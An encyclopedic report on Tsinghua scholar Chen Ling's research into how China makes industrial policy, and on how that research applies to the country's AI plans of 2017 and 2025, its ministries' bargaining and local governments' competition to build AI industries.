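# Chen Ling (陈玲) on China's industrial policy for artificial intelligence

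## Chen Ling's work and the AI policies it bears on

Chen Ling (陈玲) is a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing who studies how China makes industrial policy. Her research covers how central ministries come to agree on which industries to support, why local governments take up new industries so eagerly, and whether firms innovate more when the state gives them subsidies or tax relief.

Artificial intelligence has been a target of Chinese industrial policy at the highest level since July 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (新一代人工智能发展规划, "the 2017 AI plan"). In August 2025 the State Council added AI Plus, a policy to spread AI through the economy and public services. Much of Chen's research predates both documents, and it deals with microchips, electric cars and nuclear power far more than with AI. It matters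 for AI because many of the ministries, city governments and policy tools she studied are now part of AI policy too.

### Her post and her research centre

Tsinghua University lists Chen as a professor in its School of Public Policy and Management. She also took her doctorate at Tsinghua, according to *part time research fellows*, a staff page of the university's Center for Industrial Development and Environmental Governance (CIDEG), a policy research institute. CIDEG's *国际科技创新中心指数 2025* (2025), the Chinese edition of a yearly ranking of innovative cities, lists her as now the centre's director (主任). Some English-language pages are out of date. Georgetown University's *Chen Ling*, a profile from a US-China dialogue programme, still lists her as an associate professor and the centre's vice director. It gives her fields as the public policy process, science and technology policy, and high-tech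 industrial policy, which fit her publications well. Several other academics share the name 陈玲, including one at Tsinghua's journalism school.

Tsinghua founded CIDEG in September 2005 and made it an independent university-level institute the following year. CIDEG acknowledges in its introduction that Toyota sponsors it, which is relevant to its researchers' work on the car industry. Like many others, the centre has moved towards AI. It devoted an issue of its research newsletter to industrial policy in October 2023 and one to AI governance in June 2024.

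### What she has written, and how much of it is about AI

Chen's publication list at Tsinghua University runs to 2023 and extends well beyond industry to carbon markets, Yellow River protection and the use of experts during Covid-19. Three lines of work on the list bear on state support for AI.

Her oldest line of research is about how policy gets made in Beijing. It starts with a 2006 article on bureaucracy and negotiation, which she developed into a chapter on Chinese industrial policy for a 2008 OECD review. Her 2011 book, *Institutions, Elites and Consensus*, continues this work. The best-known piece in English is probably the 2016 *Research Policy* article she wrote with Barry Naughton, an economist at the University of California, San Diego. It is about China's return to "techno-industrial policy", their term for industrial policy aimed at particular technologies and high-technology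 industries.

She has also written about local governments. In 2010 she, Lin and Xue published a paper on the "dual incentives" that lead local officials to promote a new industry, and that year they presented a conference paper applying the idea to new-energy cars, the Chinese category that covers electric and plug-in hybrid vehicles. Another 2010 article compared how Shanghai, Suzhou and Wuxi tried to attract entrepreneurs returning from abroad. In 2013, with Zhao and Xue, she examined why local governments behave so differently under the same central policy.

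Her work on firms came later and is more statistical. She and Wenhui Yang published a 2016 study of whether government research subsidies raise innovation among listed companies, and a 2019 study of whether tax credits for research and development do the same.

The industry Chen has studied most often is integrated circuits, or microchips. In 2010 she wrote about China's place in the global division of labour in chips, and in 2016 she and her co-authors used surveys of industry experts to compare Chinese and American capacity to innovate in the field. She also published two articles on nuclear power, in 2011 and 2012, and one study each of ride-hailing, shared bicycles and the approval of genetically modified rice. Of these subjects, chips have the most direct connection with AI, since training large models depends on them.

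Very little of Chen's work is about AI. No title on the list of her publications to 2023 concerns industrial policy for AI. The closest are an article with Sun and Xue on algorithmic fairness and the governance of algorithms, which concerns regulation, and a 2021 article with Bu on industrial policy in the digital age. The 2021 article takes as its case "new infrastructure", the official label for digital facilities such as 5G networks, data centres and AI computing. In June 2023 she also gave an interview to the Shanghai news site The Paper about disputes over industrial policy and the future of the digital economy. Applying her findings to AI start-ups or municipal AI programmes therefore means inferring from chips, cars and listed companies in general, and the inference can fail where AI differs from them.

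More recently, she has been credited as one of a large team on a text that does discuss AI, the Global Innovation Hubs Index. Her centre produces this city ranking with Nature Research Intelligence, and she is its chief scientist. Xue Lan, her frequent co-author, chairs the index's committee and has also headed the national expert committee on AI governance. The 2025 edition scored 113 large cities and metropolitan areas on 30 indicators and ranked 12 smaller ones separately. San Francisco–San Jose came first, followed by New York, Beijing and the Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao Greater Bay Area. CIDEG attributes much of the change in the rankings to AI. Venture capital in San Francisco–San Jose grew by 111 per cent, driven by the AI industry, and the Greater Bay Area led the world with 9,535 international patent applications in AI. Hangzhou entered the top 20 for technological and industrial innovation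 as AI companies clustered around its leading firms.

The team had already opened its summary in the 2024 edition of CIDEG's *GIHI* with generative AI. Such an index is good evidence of where AI patents and money are concentrated, but weak evidence about policy, because a city can score well with or without help from its government and the scoring does not separate the two cases. The team's remarks on AI are also not necessarily Chen's personal view.

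### Industrial policy as a term

Industrial policy means government measures that favour particular industries or activities in order to change what an economy produces. A subsidy for chip factories is a clear example. A tax credit for research also counts, even if firms in any industry can claim it, because it favours an activity. A cut in the general rate of company tax does not count, because it does not steer what firms make.

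"Industrial policy" is a contentious term in China. Welch (2024), in *Debating China's Industrial Policy + Jordan in London*, introduces it through a public debate between two Chinese economists, Justin Yifu Lin and Zhang Weiying, at Peking University in November 2016. Lin argues that the first firm to enter a new industry takes a risk, and later entrants learn from its experience without paying for it, so too few firms will go first unless the state compensates them. He adds that a state with limited funds has to choose which industries to support. Zhang answers that nobody, least of all officials, can foresee which technologies will succeed, and that once the state offers money for a chosen industry, entrepreneurs put their effort into getting the money.

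The central question is how much an official can know in advance. Chen addressed it in an early 2017 article, "How to Cope with Deep Uncertainty in Industrial Policy Decision". The problem is acute in AI. Large language models, which now dominate the field, hardly existed when the State Council drew up its plan that year.

### The 2017 AI plan

AI first appeared in the premier's annual Government Work Report in March 2017, and the State Council issued its AI development plan four months later. Individual ministries already had their own AI programmes, but the plan made AI a national strategy and attached dates and sums of money to it.

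| Target year | Aim for Chinese AI | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the world's most advanced in technology and applications | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major advances in basic theory; world-leading in some technologies and applications | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading overall; a main world centre of AI innovation | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

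The planners wanted the core AI industry to grow by a little over 20 per cent a year throughout the 2020s. Related industries, those that AI would stimulate or change, were to grow fivefold between 2020 and 2025, or about 38 per cent a year, and then only double by 2030. So the planners expected AI to expand fastest into the rest of the economy in the first half of the decade. The figures for related industries are much less precise than those for the core industry, since they depend on which industries are counted as related.

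The State Council set six groups of tasks to meet these goals: an open system of AI research, a "smart economy", a "smart society", closer links between civilian and military AI, digital infrastructure, and a set of major research projects. It wanted the first ethical norms for AI in some fields by 2020, and the beginnings of a body of law by 2025. The Ministry of Science and Technology led the work of carrying out the plan. In December 2017 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees manufacturing and telecoms, issued its own three-year programme. From 2019 the science ministry also began designating cities and regions as pilot zones to try out AI policies.

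From 2017 to early 2020, China's AI policy put growth first. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, calls this period the "Go-Go Era", a time of ambitious goals, heavy investment and minimal regulation, and links the plan to China's wider economic strategy. Beijing was looking for new sources of growth and already had an industrial policy for advanced manufacturing, Made in China 2025. The plan added AI to an existing programme of technological upgrading, which is one reason Chen's earlier work on such programmes is relevant.

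### From ChatGPT to AI Plus

Chinese regulators were already working on AI before the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the dates only partly support the idea that ChatGPT prompted Beijing to act. According to the timeline in *Artificial Intelligence*, a page by MERICS, the Berlin institute for research on China, the authorities opened an online portal in August 2022 where companies had to file their recommendation algorithms, and they later built the licensing of large language models on it. Their rules on AI-generated images, audio and text came out in the same month as ChatGPT.

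The top leadership's attention to general-purpose models did change. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's inner leadership, called for attention to the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. That July the internet regulator and six other agencies issued interim rules for generative AI services. The final version was considerably softer than the draft and exempted companies that develop models without offering them to the public. MERICS finds that 9 percent of all party and state documents in 2024 mentioned artificial intelligence. Officials can mention AI without committing money to it, so the figure measures how fashionable the topic had become across the bureaucracy and is weak evidence about spending.

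The phrase "AI Plus" entered the Government Work Report in March 2024. It echoes "Internet Plus", an initiative from 2015. *"AI+" Initiative*, by three Chinese lawyers, Zhou, Zhu and Dong, credits the earlier initiative with fuelling the country's consumer internet boom. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released a reasoning model that anyone could download and that came close to OpenAI's best at the time. The release made it much easier to argue that China could build strong models despite American limits on chip exports, and that the pressing task was to put them to use. At a Politburo study session on AI that April, Xi Jinping called for both self-reliance in the technology and a strong orientation towards applications.

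The State Council issued its Opinions on AI Plus on 21 August 2025. They call for AI to be widely and deeply integrated by 2027 with six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. CKGSB's *AI+* (2025), an interview published by the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business, gives the 2027 target for smart terminals and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) as a penetration rate above 70 per cent. The State Council set a target of over 90 per cent for 2030, and for 2035 it gave only a general aim, a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society". It put the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, in charge of coordination.

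The State Council's 2017 plan measured AI output in yuan, while its 2025 target measures use. Output and use need not rise together, since a country may use AI widely but buy much of it from abroad, or have a large AI industry whose products few local firms adopt. The new measure is also vaguer than the old one, because the State Council did not specify whether the 70 per cent refers to firms, people or devices. Local officials who have to report progress will therefore have some room to choose what to count.

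Some observers read AI Plus as a sign that China's leadership cares about practical applications and has little interest in the race to AGI. Johnson (2025), writing in the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief*, argues that the leadership is pursuing both. In his account, a meeting at the industry ministry in June 2025 and the AI Plus policy in August tied the most advanced models to industrial upgrading. This made AGI part of the country's plan for modernisation, with state institutions, elite laboratories and firms mobilised for it. He may well be right about the intention, but the numerical targets in AI Plus are weak evidence for it because they concern adoption, and a government could meet them without coming near AGI.

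Sun Tianshu, the professor whom CKGSB interviewed, thinks many companies do not know how to organise themselves around AI and struggle to pick the right uses for it. An adoption target does not remove that difficulty, and firms may adopt AI just to be counted towards it.

Since then, ministries have been turning the general policy into programmes for particular sectors. A manufacturing programme, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), aims for a "secure and reliable supply" of AI technology and an industry that ranks among the world's largest. These aims return to the 2017 goals of output and self-reliance, although the newer policy language is about adoption. The 2026 Government Work Report went further in its wording, calling for "new forms of the smart economy" (智能经济新形态). In *人工智能赋能管理科学研究*, a paper on AI in management research, 陈 (not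 Chen Ling), 曾 and colleagues (2026) take this phrase as a sign that AI has grown from a single tool into a force that reshapes research, industry and government.

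## How the central government chooses technologies to support

Chen and Naughton (2016), in *An institutionalized policy-making mechanism*, examine how general aims, such as a phrase in the premier's work report, become specific industrial policies. They argue that policymaking in China has become increasingly institutionalised and follows a regular sequence, which they model in four phases. They also argue that in innovation policy this sequence helped the government intervene much more heavily than before.

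Their evidence is China's return to industrial policy after 2003, which came in two waves, with a science plan adopted in 2006 and a programme for "strategic emerging industries" begun in 2009. Naughton (2021) covers both waves in *The Turning Point*, a book chapter that reuses material from the article. He describes fermentation, when politicians and intellectuals look for a reason to act; formulation, which ends in a general document from the State Council; specification, when ministries divide up the tasks and write detailed plans; and implementation. These are presumably the article's four phases.

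### The science plan of 2006

Zhu Rongji, premier until 2003, left the choice of industries largely to the market and ended state projects in chip fabrication, nuclear reactors and large airliners. Under his successor, Wen Jiabao, all three returned as part of a fifteen-year plan, the Medium and Long Term Program of Science and Technology.

The public version does not look much like industrial policy. Overlapping lists of technologies fill 22 of its 39 pages: 68 priority sectors, 27 frontier fields and 18 areas of basic research. The 16 "Megaprojects", large engineering projects with state funding, take up one page. Almost any advanced technology could fit somewhere on these lists, so they did little to narrow down which ones the government would support.

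The State Council then broke the plan into 99 policy initiatives and named a lead agency for each. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, got 29 and the Ministry of Finance 25, so two economic ministries led more than half of what had started as a science plan. They got this role because the planners saw firms as the main innovators, and only the economic ministries could influence firms directly, through subsidies, cheap loans and tax credits. But this meant the officials filling in the details knew more about economics than about technology, and had stronger economic interests.

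A "leading group" of senior officials, chaired by Wen, headed the Megaprojects. Tsinghua University lists a 2012 conference paper by Chen on how this group informally coordinated science policy. A five-person office in the science ministry handled daily coordination. A vice minister typically led each project, and a chief engineer planned the research.

The airliner project shows how officials dealt with competing parties. Several provinces were bidding for the project, and existing state firms had their own interests. The government created a new joint-stock company, COMAC, and had these parties buy into it. Shanghai's government became the second-largest shareholder. According to Naughton, this kind of joint ownership later became a common way to organise industrial policy.

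### Strategic emerging industries

The second wave moved faster. In February 2009, after the global financial crisis had reached China, Beijing announced support for ten mostly traditional industries such as steel and cars. Policymakers then wanted a longer-term justification for intervening. That autumn Wen held brainstorming sessions with 47 scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs, and concluded that great crises lead to technological breakthroughs and that the countries that master the new technologies dominate afterwards. He said China had missed four such chances since the 1700s. In November he announced the programme and named seven sectors, and the rest of the leadership endorsed it a month later.

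The ministries' formal negotiations started only after that. In February 2010 a coordinating group from 20 ministries met for the first time. The NDRC chaired the group, and one of its vice ministers was in charge of the drafting. The group held meetings in Wuhan, Shenyang and Shenzhen with state enterprises and a few private firms. It also drew on studies from the national academies of science and engineering, and gathered 3,000 pages of reference material. By then there was little disagreement about having a programme, and the arguments were mostly about its scope.

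The scope grew to include high-end machinery as a sector, although much of this machinery was not new in China or anywhere else. New drugs and genetically modified organisms merged into one sector, biotechnology, which kept the number of sectors at seven. "Electric vehicles" became "new energy vehicles" to include hybrids. Naughton attributes these changes to the NDRC's influence over the procedure.

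The State Council issued its general decision in October 2010. Ministries then wrote about two dozen plans for individual industries, and the original drafting group combined them into a single document, which the State Council approved in July 2012. The government budget was to supply only 5 to 15 per cent of the money, and the rest would come from loans, stock markets, bonds and investment funds. Between January 2011 and June 2014, the State Council and the ministries issued 439 policies to carry out the programme.

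### Why the plans grew

In both waves, the detailed policy went further than the general document. Naughton thinks the procedure caused this, because leaders state a direction in vague terms and the ministries that make it specific have subsidies and projects to run. *Top-level Design for Supremacy*, a study of economic policymaking under Xi Jinping, cites Chen and Naughton for the related point that vague instructions let Chinese officials take part in decisions earlier than officials in other countries do.

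Heilmann and Shih, in *The Rise of Industrial Policy in China, 1978-2012*, instead trace the same turn to a core group of advocates who drew on Japanese ideas and built a coalition in the 1990s through research projects and drafting work. Its views came to dominate the top policymaking bodies under Wen and Hu Jintao, then the party leader. On this account, who ran the procedure mattered more than the procedure itself. The two waves are not enough to choose between these explanations, because both took place under the same premier, who wanted more intervention, and both ended in a programme. The same procedure under a sceptical premier would be a better test.

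China Data Lab's *How China's State Council Coordinates Policy* finds that the State Council's leading groups vary a good deal in what they achieve, and that coordinating is harder when ministries want different things. The 20-ministry group probably succeeded partly because Wen had settled so much in advance.

### The best option or a compromise

In the title of a 2010 article in *Management World*, Chen, Zhao Jing and Xue Lan ask whether policymakers in China's economic transition pick the best option (择优) or compromise (折衷). They propose a model centred on consensus. The same year, they gave a conference paper on healthcare reform with a similar title, so the question is not specific to technology.

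Picking the best option, in the ordinary sense, requires a shared standard for comparing the options and someone with the authority to turn a ministry down. A compromise only requires that each ministry that could block the policy gets enough to go along with it. By this test, the strategic emerging industries look like a compromise, at least in their scope. Compromise is not always the worse result, though. Widening "electric vehicles" to include hybrids gave the programme some protection in case batteries stayed expensive.

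In a review of research on how ministries make joint decisions, Wu Wenqiang (2020) finds that they reach consensus through persuasion, bargaining and coalitions, and that some use their information, expertise and networks to gain more influence than others. The NDRC's role in 2010 fits this pattern well.

The East is Read's *When China's Industrial Policy Works — and When It Doesn't* presents Wei Chen and Shiping Tang's comparison of China's success in high-speed rail with its long struggle to build a world-class conventional car industry. They argue that the Ministry of Railways made the difference because it could centralise purchasing, set technical standards and bargain with foreign suppliers. A strong lead agency like this can choose one option and hold everyone to it, even if the choice is a mistake. A new kind of software is also much harder to specify in advance than a railway.

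Chen's two co-authors, Xue and Zhao, later argued in *Truncated Decision Making and Deliberative Implementation* (2018) that the government often cuts decisions short so that it can respond quickly, then deliberates while carrying out the policy. But by the time anyone discusses the difficulties, ministries and firms may have committed their money.

### Deep uncertainty

Researchers on decision-making call uncertainty deep when decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely the possible outcomes are, or how to value them. An official considering a new technology may not know whether it will work, what it will cost in ten years, what people will use it for, or which of several designs will win. Consulting more experts helps only if they can answer these questions. Chen wrote about deep uncertainty in industrial policy in a 2017 article and returned to the subject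 in a 2022 article on information, rules and discretion.

Chen, Sun and Fu (2024) study policy coordination and innovation in large technical systems by tracing fifty years of China's efforts to catch up in nuclear power. Firms had to invest in equipment and skills that had little other use. Suppliers did not know whether orders would come, and buyers did not know whether domestic suppliers could deliver, so firms invested too little. The government reduced this uncertainty through four coordination mechanisms: national will, administrative orders, signals of consensus and market competition. To escape dependence on foreign technology, Chen and her coauthors recommend setting binding targets for the domestic share of equipment and using several of these mechanisms together.

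This is a single case, and a favourable one for planners, since working reactors already existed abroad. Most of the uncertainty was about orders and supplies, and a government can reduce that kind of uncertainty by committing itself. A commitment from Beijing in 2017 could not have shown that large language models would work. The three authors do not discuss AI in that summary of their findings, but their advice seems to suit chips better than models, because China has a foreign leader to catch up with in chips and its domestic suppliers need reliable customers.

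Chinese planners also sort technologies by maturity to handle uncertainty. *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages* (Schindowski, Groenewegen-Lau and Zenglein, 2026) describes "future industries" as strategically important high-tech fields whose markets are still immature. A field becomes an "emerging industry" once its science leads to products that can sell. This sorting lets officials put off some choices, but they still have to decide which fields count as strategic.

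### New infrastructure and algorithms

Chen and Bu's 2021 article on industrial policy in the digital age takes "new infrastructure" as its case, and the label's history resembles that of the earlier programmes. According to the Chinese news site Huanqiu, the leadership's 2018 economic conference was the first central meeting to use the label, and it named AI, the industrial internet and the internet of things. In March 2020 the Politburo's standing committee called for faster construction of 5G networks and data centres. The NDRC did not define the term until 20 April 2020, China Electronics News reported. Its definition covered information infrastructure, infrastructure that merges digital technology with older systems, and infrastructure for innovation. The top leaders were therefore asking for more new infrastructure before the planning agency had said what it was, as one would expect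 from Chen and Naughton's account.

Building digital infrastructure is less of a bet on a single firm than subsidising one maker of electric cars, because many firms can use the same data centre, including firms that do not exist yet. This is an inference from the nature of the policy and may not be Chen and Bu's own reasoning. Some of the bet remains, because someone still has to decide how many data centres to build and which chips to use. CCID, a think tank whose figures China Electronics News used, put investment in the main areas of new infrastructure at about 1 trillion yuan in 2020, with 52 per cent going to data centres, 27 per cent to 5G, 11 per cent to the industrial internet and 10 per cent to AI.

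Chen's 2022 article with Sun and Xue on algorithmic fairness covers foreign experience and China's own attempts to govern algorithms. China's rules on recommendation algorithms appeared the same year. According to the Carnegie Endowment, they gave users some control over personalisation and also required platforms to promote official values. Chen's 2023 conference paper on financial technology is about how disruptive technologies and the politics of regulating them develop together. She evidently sees promotion and regulation as connected, but these titles are only slight evidence of how she would balance the two for AI.

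The 2023 rules for generative AI are a good example of bargaining over that balance, although the comparison with the consensus model is this report's inference, not Chen's. The internet regulator's first draft required all training data to be true and accurate, which developers could not have guaranteed. Scholars held roundtables and proposed specific changes, and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final version was softer. The NDRC signed it second, ahead of five other agencies, and the order of signatures is one measure of influence in China's bureaucracy.

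### The 2017 AI plan

Chen and Naughton published their article the year before the State Council issued its AI plan, so applying their model to the plan is an inference from their work. The table compares the steps one would expect from the earlier programmes with the documented events.

| Stage | Expected from the earlier programmes | Documented for the AI plan |
|---|---|---|
| Fermentation | Leaders and experts look for a rationale | Ministries had AI programmes of their own; a 2016 national strategy stressed "intelligent" technologies |
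| Formulation | Ministries consult experts and argue over scope | The State Council issued the plan in July 2017 |
| Specification | Ministries divide the tasks and write detailed plans | The industry ministry issued a three-year programme in December 2017 |
| Implementation | Central and local agencies use many tools at once | The science ministry coordinated and set up advisory committees; local governments wrote their own strategies |

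The evidence is much better for what happened after July 2017 than for what came before. These events do not show who first proposed the plan, which experts the drafters listened to or what the ministries disagreed about, and filling these gaps from the 2010 case would be guesswork. The plan's breadth does not show how much the ministries disagreed, since it could have come from hard bargaining or from a lack of serious disagreement.

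Agreement seems to have been fairly easy to reach. Naughton, Xiao and Xu (2023), in *The Trajectory of China's Industrial Policies*, argue that by 2016 planners were choosing technologies as interdependent parts of a single "intelligent, green and ubiquitous" technological revolution, rather than picking promising sectors one at a time as they had before. After that, there was little need to make a separate case for AI. Officials also had a recent model for dividing up the work. An appendix to the State Council's *National 13th Five-Year Plan for the Development of Strategic Emerging Industries* (2016), which came out eight months before the AI plan, assigned ministries to each technology. There was also less new money to fight over because, as the Carnegie Endowment points out, the AI plan mainly redirected existing government venture funds towards AI.

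Naughton and colleagues find that security has overtaken economic growth as the main objective of industrial policy since 2020, under pressure from American technology restrictions and the pandemic. Officials still have not defined the "key core technologies" they have promoted for more than a decade, so the ministries have as much room for interpretation as they had in 2006.

Control of AI policy has also moved from the science ministry under the 2017 plan to the NDRC under AI Plus. Responsibility for the 2006 science plan passed to the economic ministries in much the same way, but far more quickly. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the NDRC gained its role in AI because, after ChatGPT and with the economy slowing, the leadership wanted an agency that would weigh growth against control. These events probably explain most of the change, since it came years after the ministries had divided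 up the 2017 plan.

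## Why local governments compete to build AI industries

After the ministries divided up the 2017 AI plan, much of the work of building an AI industry fell to provinces and cities, as in most Chinese industrial policy. Fang, Li and Lu (2025), in *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, gathered about 3 million documents that central, provincial and city governments published between 2000 and 2022, and used large language models to identify those that steer particular industries. To limit errors, they broke the questions into small steps, had the models quote the passage behind each answer, and combined several models' answers on the most important tasks.

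A study of China's industrial policies identified about 768,000 policy documents. According to *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, a summary of the study by SCCEI, a Stanford University research centre, the central government issued 13 per cent of them, provinces 45 per cent and cities 39 per cent. The summary's headline figure for the local share is a rounder 80 per cent. Counting documents gives a two-page notice the same weight as a billion-yuan fund, so it measures policy activity better than spending. Local governments' share of public spending on science and technology rose from 48 per cent in 2007–2011 to 59 per cent in 2015–2016, according to an essay on local AI policy published by Nesta, a British innovation foundation.

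### The two incentives

The "dual incentives" (双重激励) in Chen, Lin and Xue's 2010 model are presumably money and promotion, which recur in most research on Chinese local government. A new industry brings a city investment, jobs and tax revenue. It also gives the city's leaders results to show their superiors, who, as SCCEI notes, judge them partly on investment, industrial upgrading and revenue.

The two incentives can diverge, because an industry may look impressive in a work report and never pay for itself. The ways they combine suggest four strategies, although this classification is an inference from the model's logic and not Chen's own.

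| | Strong career reward | Weak career reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong fiscal return** | Invest early and heavily | Build the industry up quietly |
| **Weak fiscal return** | Announce plans and showcase projects | Wait, or copy the national plan |

There is good evidence for the career incentive. Xiong Ruixiang and Wang Kangkai (2017), in *地方官员晋升激励、产业政策与资源配置效率*, matched data on industrial firms with data on city party secretaries for 2000 to 2007. The stronger a secretary's promotion incentive, the more likely the city was to back industries that Beijing favoured but that did not necessarily suit local production. The mismatch was worse in poorer cities and in those with a large state sector. It shrank markedly when they excluded industries emphasised in the national five-year plans, so much of it seems to have come from following Beijing's priorities. AI has been prominent among those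 priorities since 2017, so the same distortion is likely there, but the study's data end too early to test this.

Fang and colleagues find that cities follow their province's choice of industries more closely in provinces where the leaders of more cities are competing for promotion. They also find that when a mayor or party secretary moves to another city, the new city's choices shift somewhat towards those of the old one. This effect is about a third as large as that of the new city's own earlier choices.

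Chen and her co-authors presented their paper on new-energy cars in June 2010, when the industry barely existed. In 2009, four central agencies had begun subsidising electric buses and public fleets in selected cities. In 2010 they extended the subsidies to private buyers in six cities, where local governments could add their own money. MacroPolo (2020), a think tank on the Chinese economy, credits local incentives with creating the early market. It also finds that Beijing intervened again once the subsidies became very expensive and local competition had not produced the leading firms it wanted.

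That verdict looks less settled now. Shenzhen, which had little history of car-making, produced 2.93 million new-energy vehicles in 2024 and became China's largest car-producing city, according to CKGSB. Its rise suggests that ten years may be too short to judge a local industrial policy, though it does not prove that the city's subsidies worked.

### One national plan, many responses

In their 2013 article in *Management World*, Zhao, Chen and Xue argue that local governments behave differently because they take on different roles and choose to serve different interests. Their theory concerns local government in general. For AI, it would mean that one city acts mainly as Beijing's agent and another mainly as the backer of its own firms, even though both cite the same national plan. Zheng Ailin and Lan Hailin take a similar approach to new-energy cars in *Multiple Institutional Logics, Local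 Government Response Behavior, and Regional Industrial Upgrading* (2024). They classify how nine cities in the Pearl River Delta responded to a single central policy, and look for the causes in conflicts between central, local and market priorities.

The most detailed evidence on AI comes from Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China*. They collected 580 provincial AI policy documents from 2017 to 2022 and compared the provinces' main plans with the State Council's. The State Council's plan mentions international competition or competitiveness 14 times and national security 8 times, compared with 11 and 4 times in all the provincial plans combined. Provincial officials wrote far more about services, applications and enterprises, and little about the basic theory that Beijing considered a national weakness. Anhui's planners gave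 competition between provinces as a main reason for having an AI plan, since other provinces already had one.

The provinces also differed in speed. Guizhou issued its own plan 70 days after the national one, while Beijing took 2,123 days. Seven provinces and regions, including Tibet and Hebei, had no such plan by May 2023. Beijing is far ahead of the rest of the country in AI research and firms, so a quick plan is a poor sign of a strong industry. Khanal and colleagues suspect that some governments copied the central text to show loyalty, while richer provinces took longer because they adapted it.

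They then used a method that looks for combinations of conditions shared by places with the same outcome. It linked fast adoption to a combination of strong private firms, political influence and weaker universities, as in Anhui, Fujian, Guangdong and Shandong. This result is shaky because it is based on only four cases, and one of them, Anhui, was among the slower provinces at 623 days.

Local governments differ more clearly in their ambitions. Beijing wants to lead the world in AI, and Guangdong and Shanghai want to reach an advanced international level by 2030. Eleven other provinces and cities aim to lead in particular fields. Shaanxi, for example, which has a large military industry, hopes to lead in defence applications. Most of the rest focus on their own region, and Yunnan plans products for South and Southeast Asia.

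Neither wealth nor research strength explains Guangxi's enthusiasm for AI. It is one of China's poorer regions, yet it issued 20 AI policies, more than Guangdong, and has held an AI summit with Southeast Asian countries since 2019. The three researchers credit its leaders, especially the former chairman Chen Wu, who saw AI as a way to expand trade with those countries. Career incentives may have partly motivated these leaders, but they may also have sensibly recognized that Guangxi, which borders Vietnam, is well placed for this trade.

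### What a city can offer

City governments offer benefits to industry more often than the central government does. According to SCCEI, 48 per cent of city-level industrial policies include subsidies, compared with 25 per cent of central ones, and 23 per cent include infrastructure investment, compared with 11 per cent. The central government relies more on regulation and control of market access. Fang and colleagues also find that cities usually try new tools, such as industrial funds, before provinces and the central government adopt them. Poorer cities rely more on cheap land, while richer ones can afford tax breaks.

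A cash subsidy is the simplest of these tools for an AI firm, and the easiest for another city to match. A guidance fund is a state-backed investment fund that takes stakes in companies, usually alongside private investors. The city can earn its money back if the companies succeed, but its officials or the managers they hire have to judge which ones will. A computing voucher (算力券) pays part of a firm's bill for renting computing power. It ties the aid to something AI developers need, and brings customers to local data centres if the city limits where firms can spend it.

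A young firm that sells software to a hospital or traffic department through city procurement gets revenue and a reference for other buyers. The risk is that officials buy a weak product because it is local.

Giving companies access to data and test sites costs a city little money. The city can open roads to driverless cars or let a company train a diagnostic system on hospital records, if the law and patients' privacy allow it. Khanal and colleagues think this freedom to test AI under local rules may be the most important thing provinces provide. Such access is also harder for rival cities to match, since not every city has a large port or a good hospital system.

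Local officials have become somewhat more cautious after their experience with the car industry. CKGSB reports that many now sign performance-linked agreements with carmakers and choose firms that are already doing well. Such agreements protect public money better than an up-front grant. They would suit a data centre, whose construction is easy to check, better than a research laboratory that may need years to produce results.

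### The two pilot-zone schemes

Two ministries run separate national schemes for AI pilot zones, with confusingly similar names.

| | National AI pilot zone (试验区) | AI application pilot zone (先导区) |
|---|---|---|
| **Sponsor** | Ministry of Science and Technology | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
| **First zone** | Beijing, February 2019 | Pudong in Shanghai, May 2019 |
| **Number** | 18 by the end of 2021 | 11 by 2023 |
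| **Main duties** | Demonstrate the technology, test policies, study its social effects, build infrastructure | Try out AI in industry and open up places to use it |

The science ministry's zones have the broader task, because the ministry asks them to experiment with rules and study how AI affects society. The industry ministry focuses more on getting products into factories and services. Several cities, including Beijing, Shenzhen and Hangzhou, take part in both schemes. This overlap fits Chen and Naughton's account of ministries, in which each agency builds programmes around its own responsibilities, although they did not write about these zones.

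Chongqing joined the science ministry's pilot scheme in early 2020 and issued a plan for its zone that year. Khanal and colleagues count 24 AI policies there between 2017 and 2022, behind only Shanghai and Tianjin. Chongqing is one of five places whose policies use every kind of instrument they distinguish: orders and permissions, financial incentives, training and other capacity-building, publicity, and information gathering. Yet they put it in the second-lowest of five groups for global ambition. A city evidently does not have to aim for world leadership to be a national pilot, and Chongqing seems to have pursued AI mainly for its regional economy.

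### Bidding for a firm

In a hypothetical example, an AI firm would bring benefits worth 100 million yuan to city A and 80 million to city B, because A's universities suit it better. Both cities offer subsidies to attract it. B stops bidding at about 80 million, since a larger subsidy would exceed the benefit. A therefore wins with a subsidy of about 80 million, which goes to the firm's owners, and keeps about 20 million of benefit.

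If the firm would have invested somewhere in China anyway, the country gains only if the firm would otherwise have chosen B, and the gain is the difference in fit, 20 million yuan. If the firm had preferred A from the start, the bidding would only have moved 80 million yuan from the public to the firm. The subsidy does much more good if it leads to an investment that nobody would otherwise have made.

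The career incentive can make the outcome worse. Suppose B's leaders expect an AI firm to help them win promotion, and would spend another 40 million of public money for that reason. B will now bid up to 120 million. A drops out at 100 million, so B's residents pay about 100 million for benefits worth 80 million, and the firm settles in the less suitable city.

Real cities also have to guess what a firm is worth, and the city that overestimates the most is the most likely to win the firm. These guesses are probably less accurate in AI than in most industries.

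### Inflated targets and funds

Local governments also compete in the targets they set. The State Council wanted a core AI industry of over 150 billion yuan by 2020. Khanal and colleagues add up the targets of 13 provinces and cities and get 432 billion yuan, almost three times as much.

That total includes estimates for Beijing, Zhejiang, Chongqing and Hubei, which the three researchers worked back from targets for later years, and a figure for Shanghai that uses the city's own category, "important AI industry". Without these five, the total falls to 142 billion yuan from eight provinces, which is still nearly the whole national target. For 2025, eight places that set targets for the core industry planned a combined 704 billion yuan, against a national goal of 400 billion.

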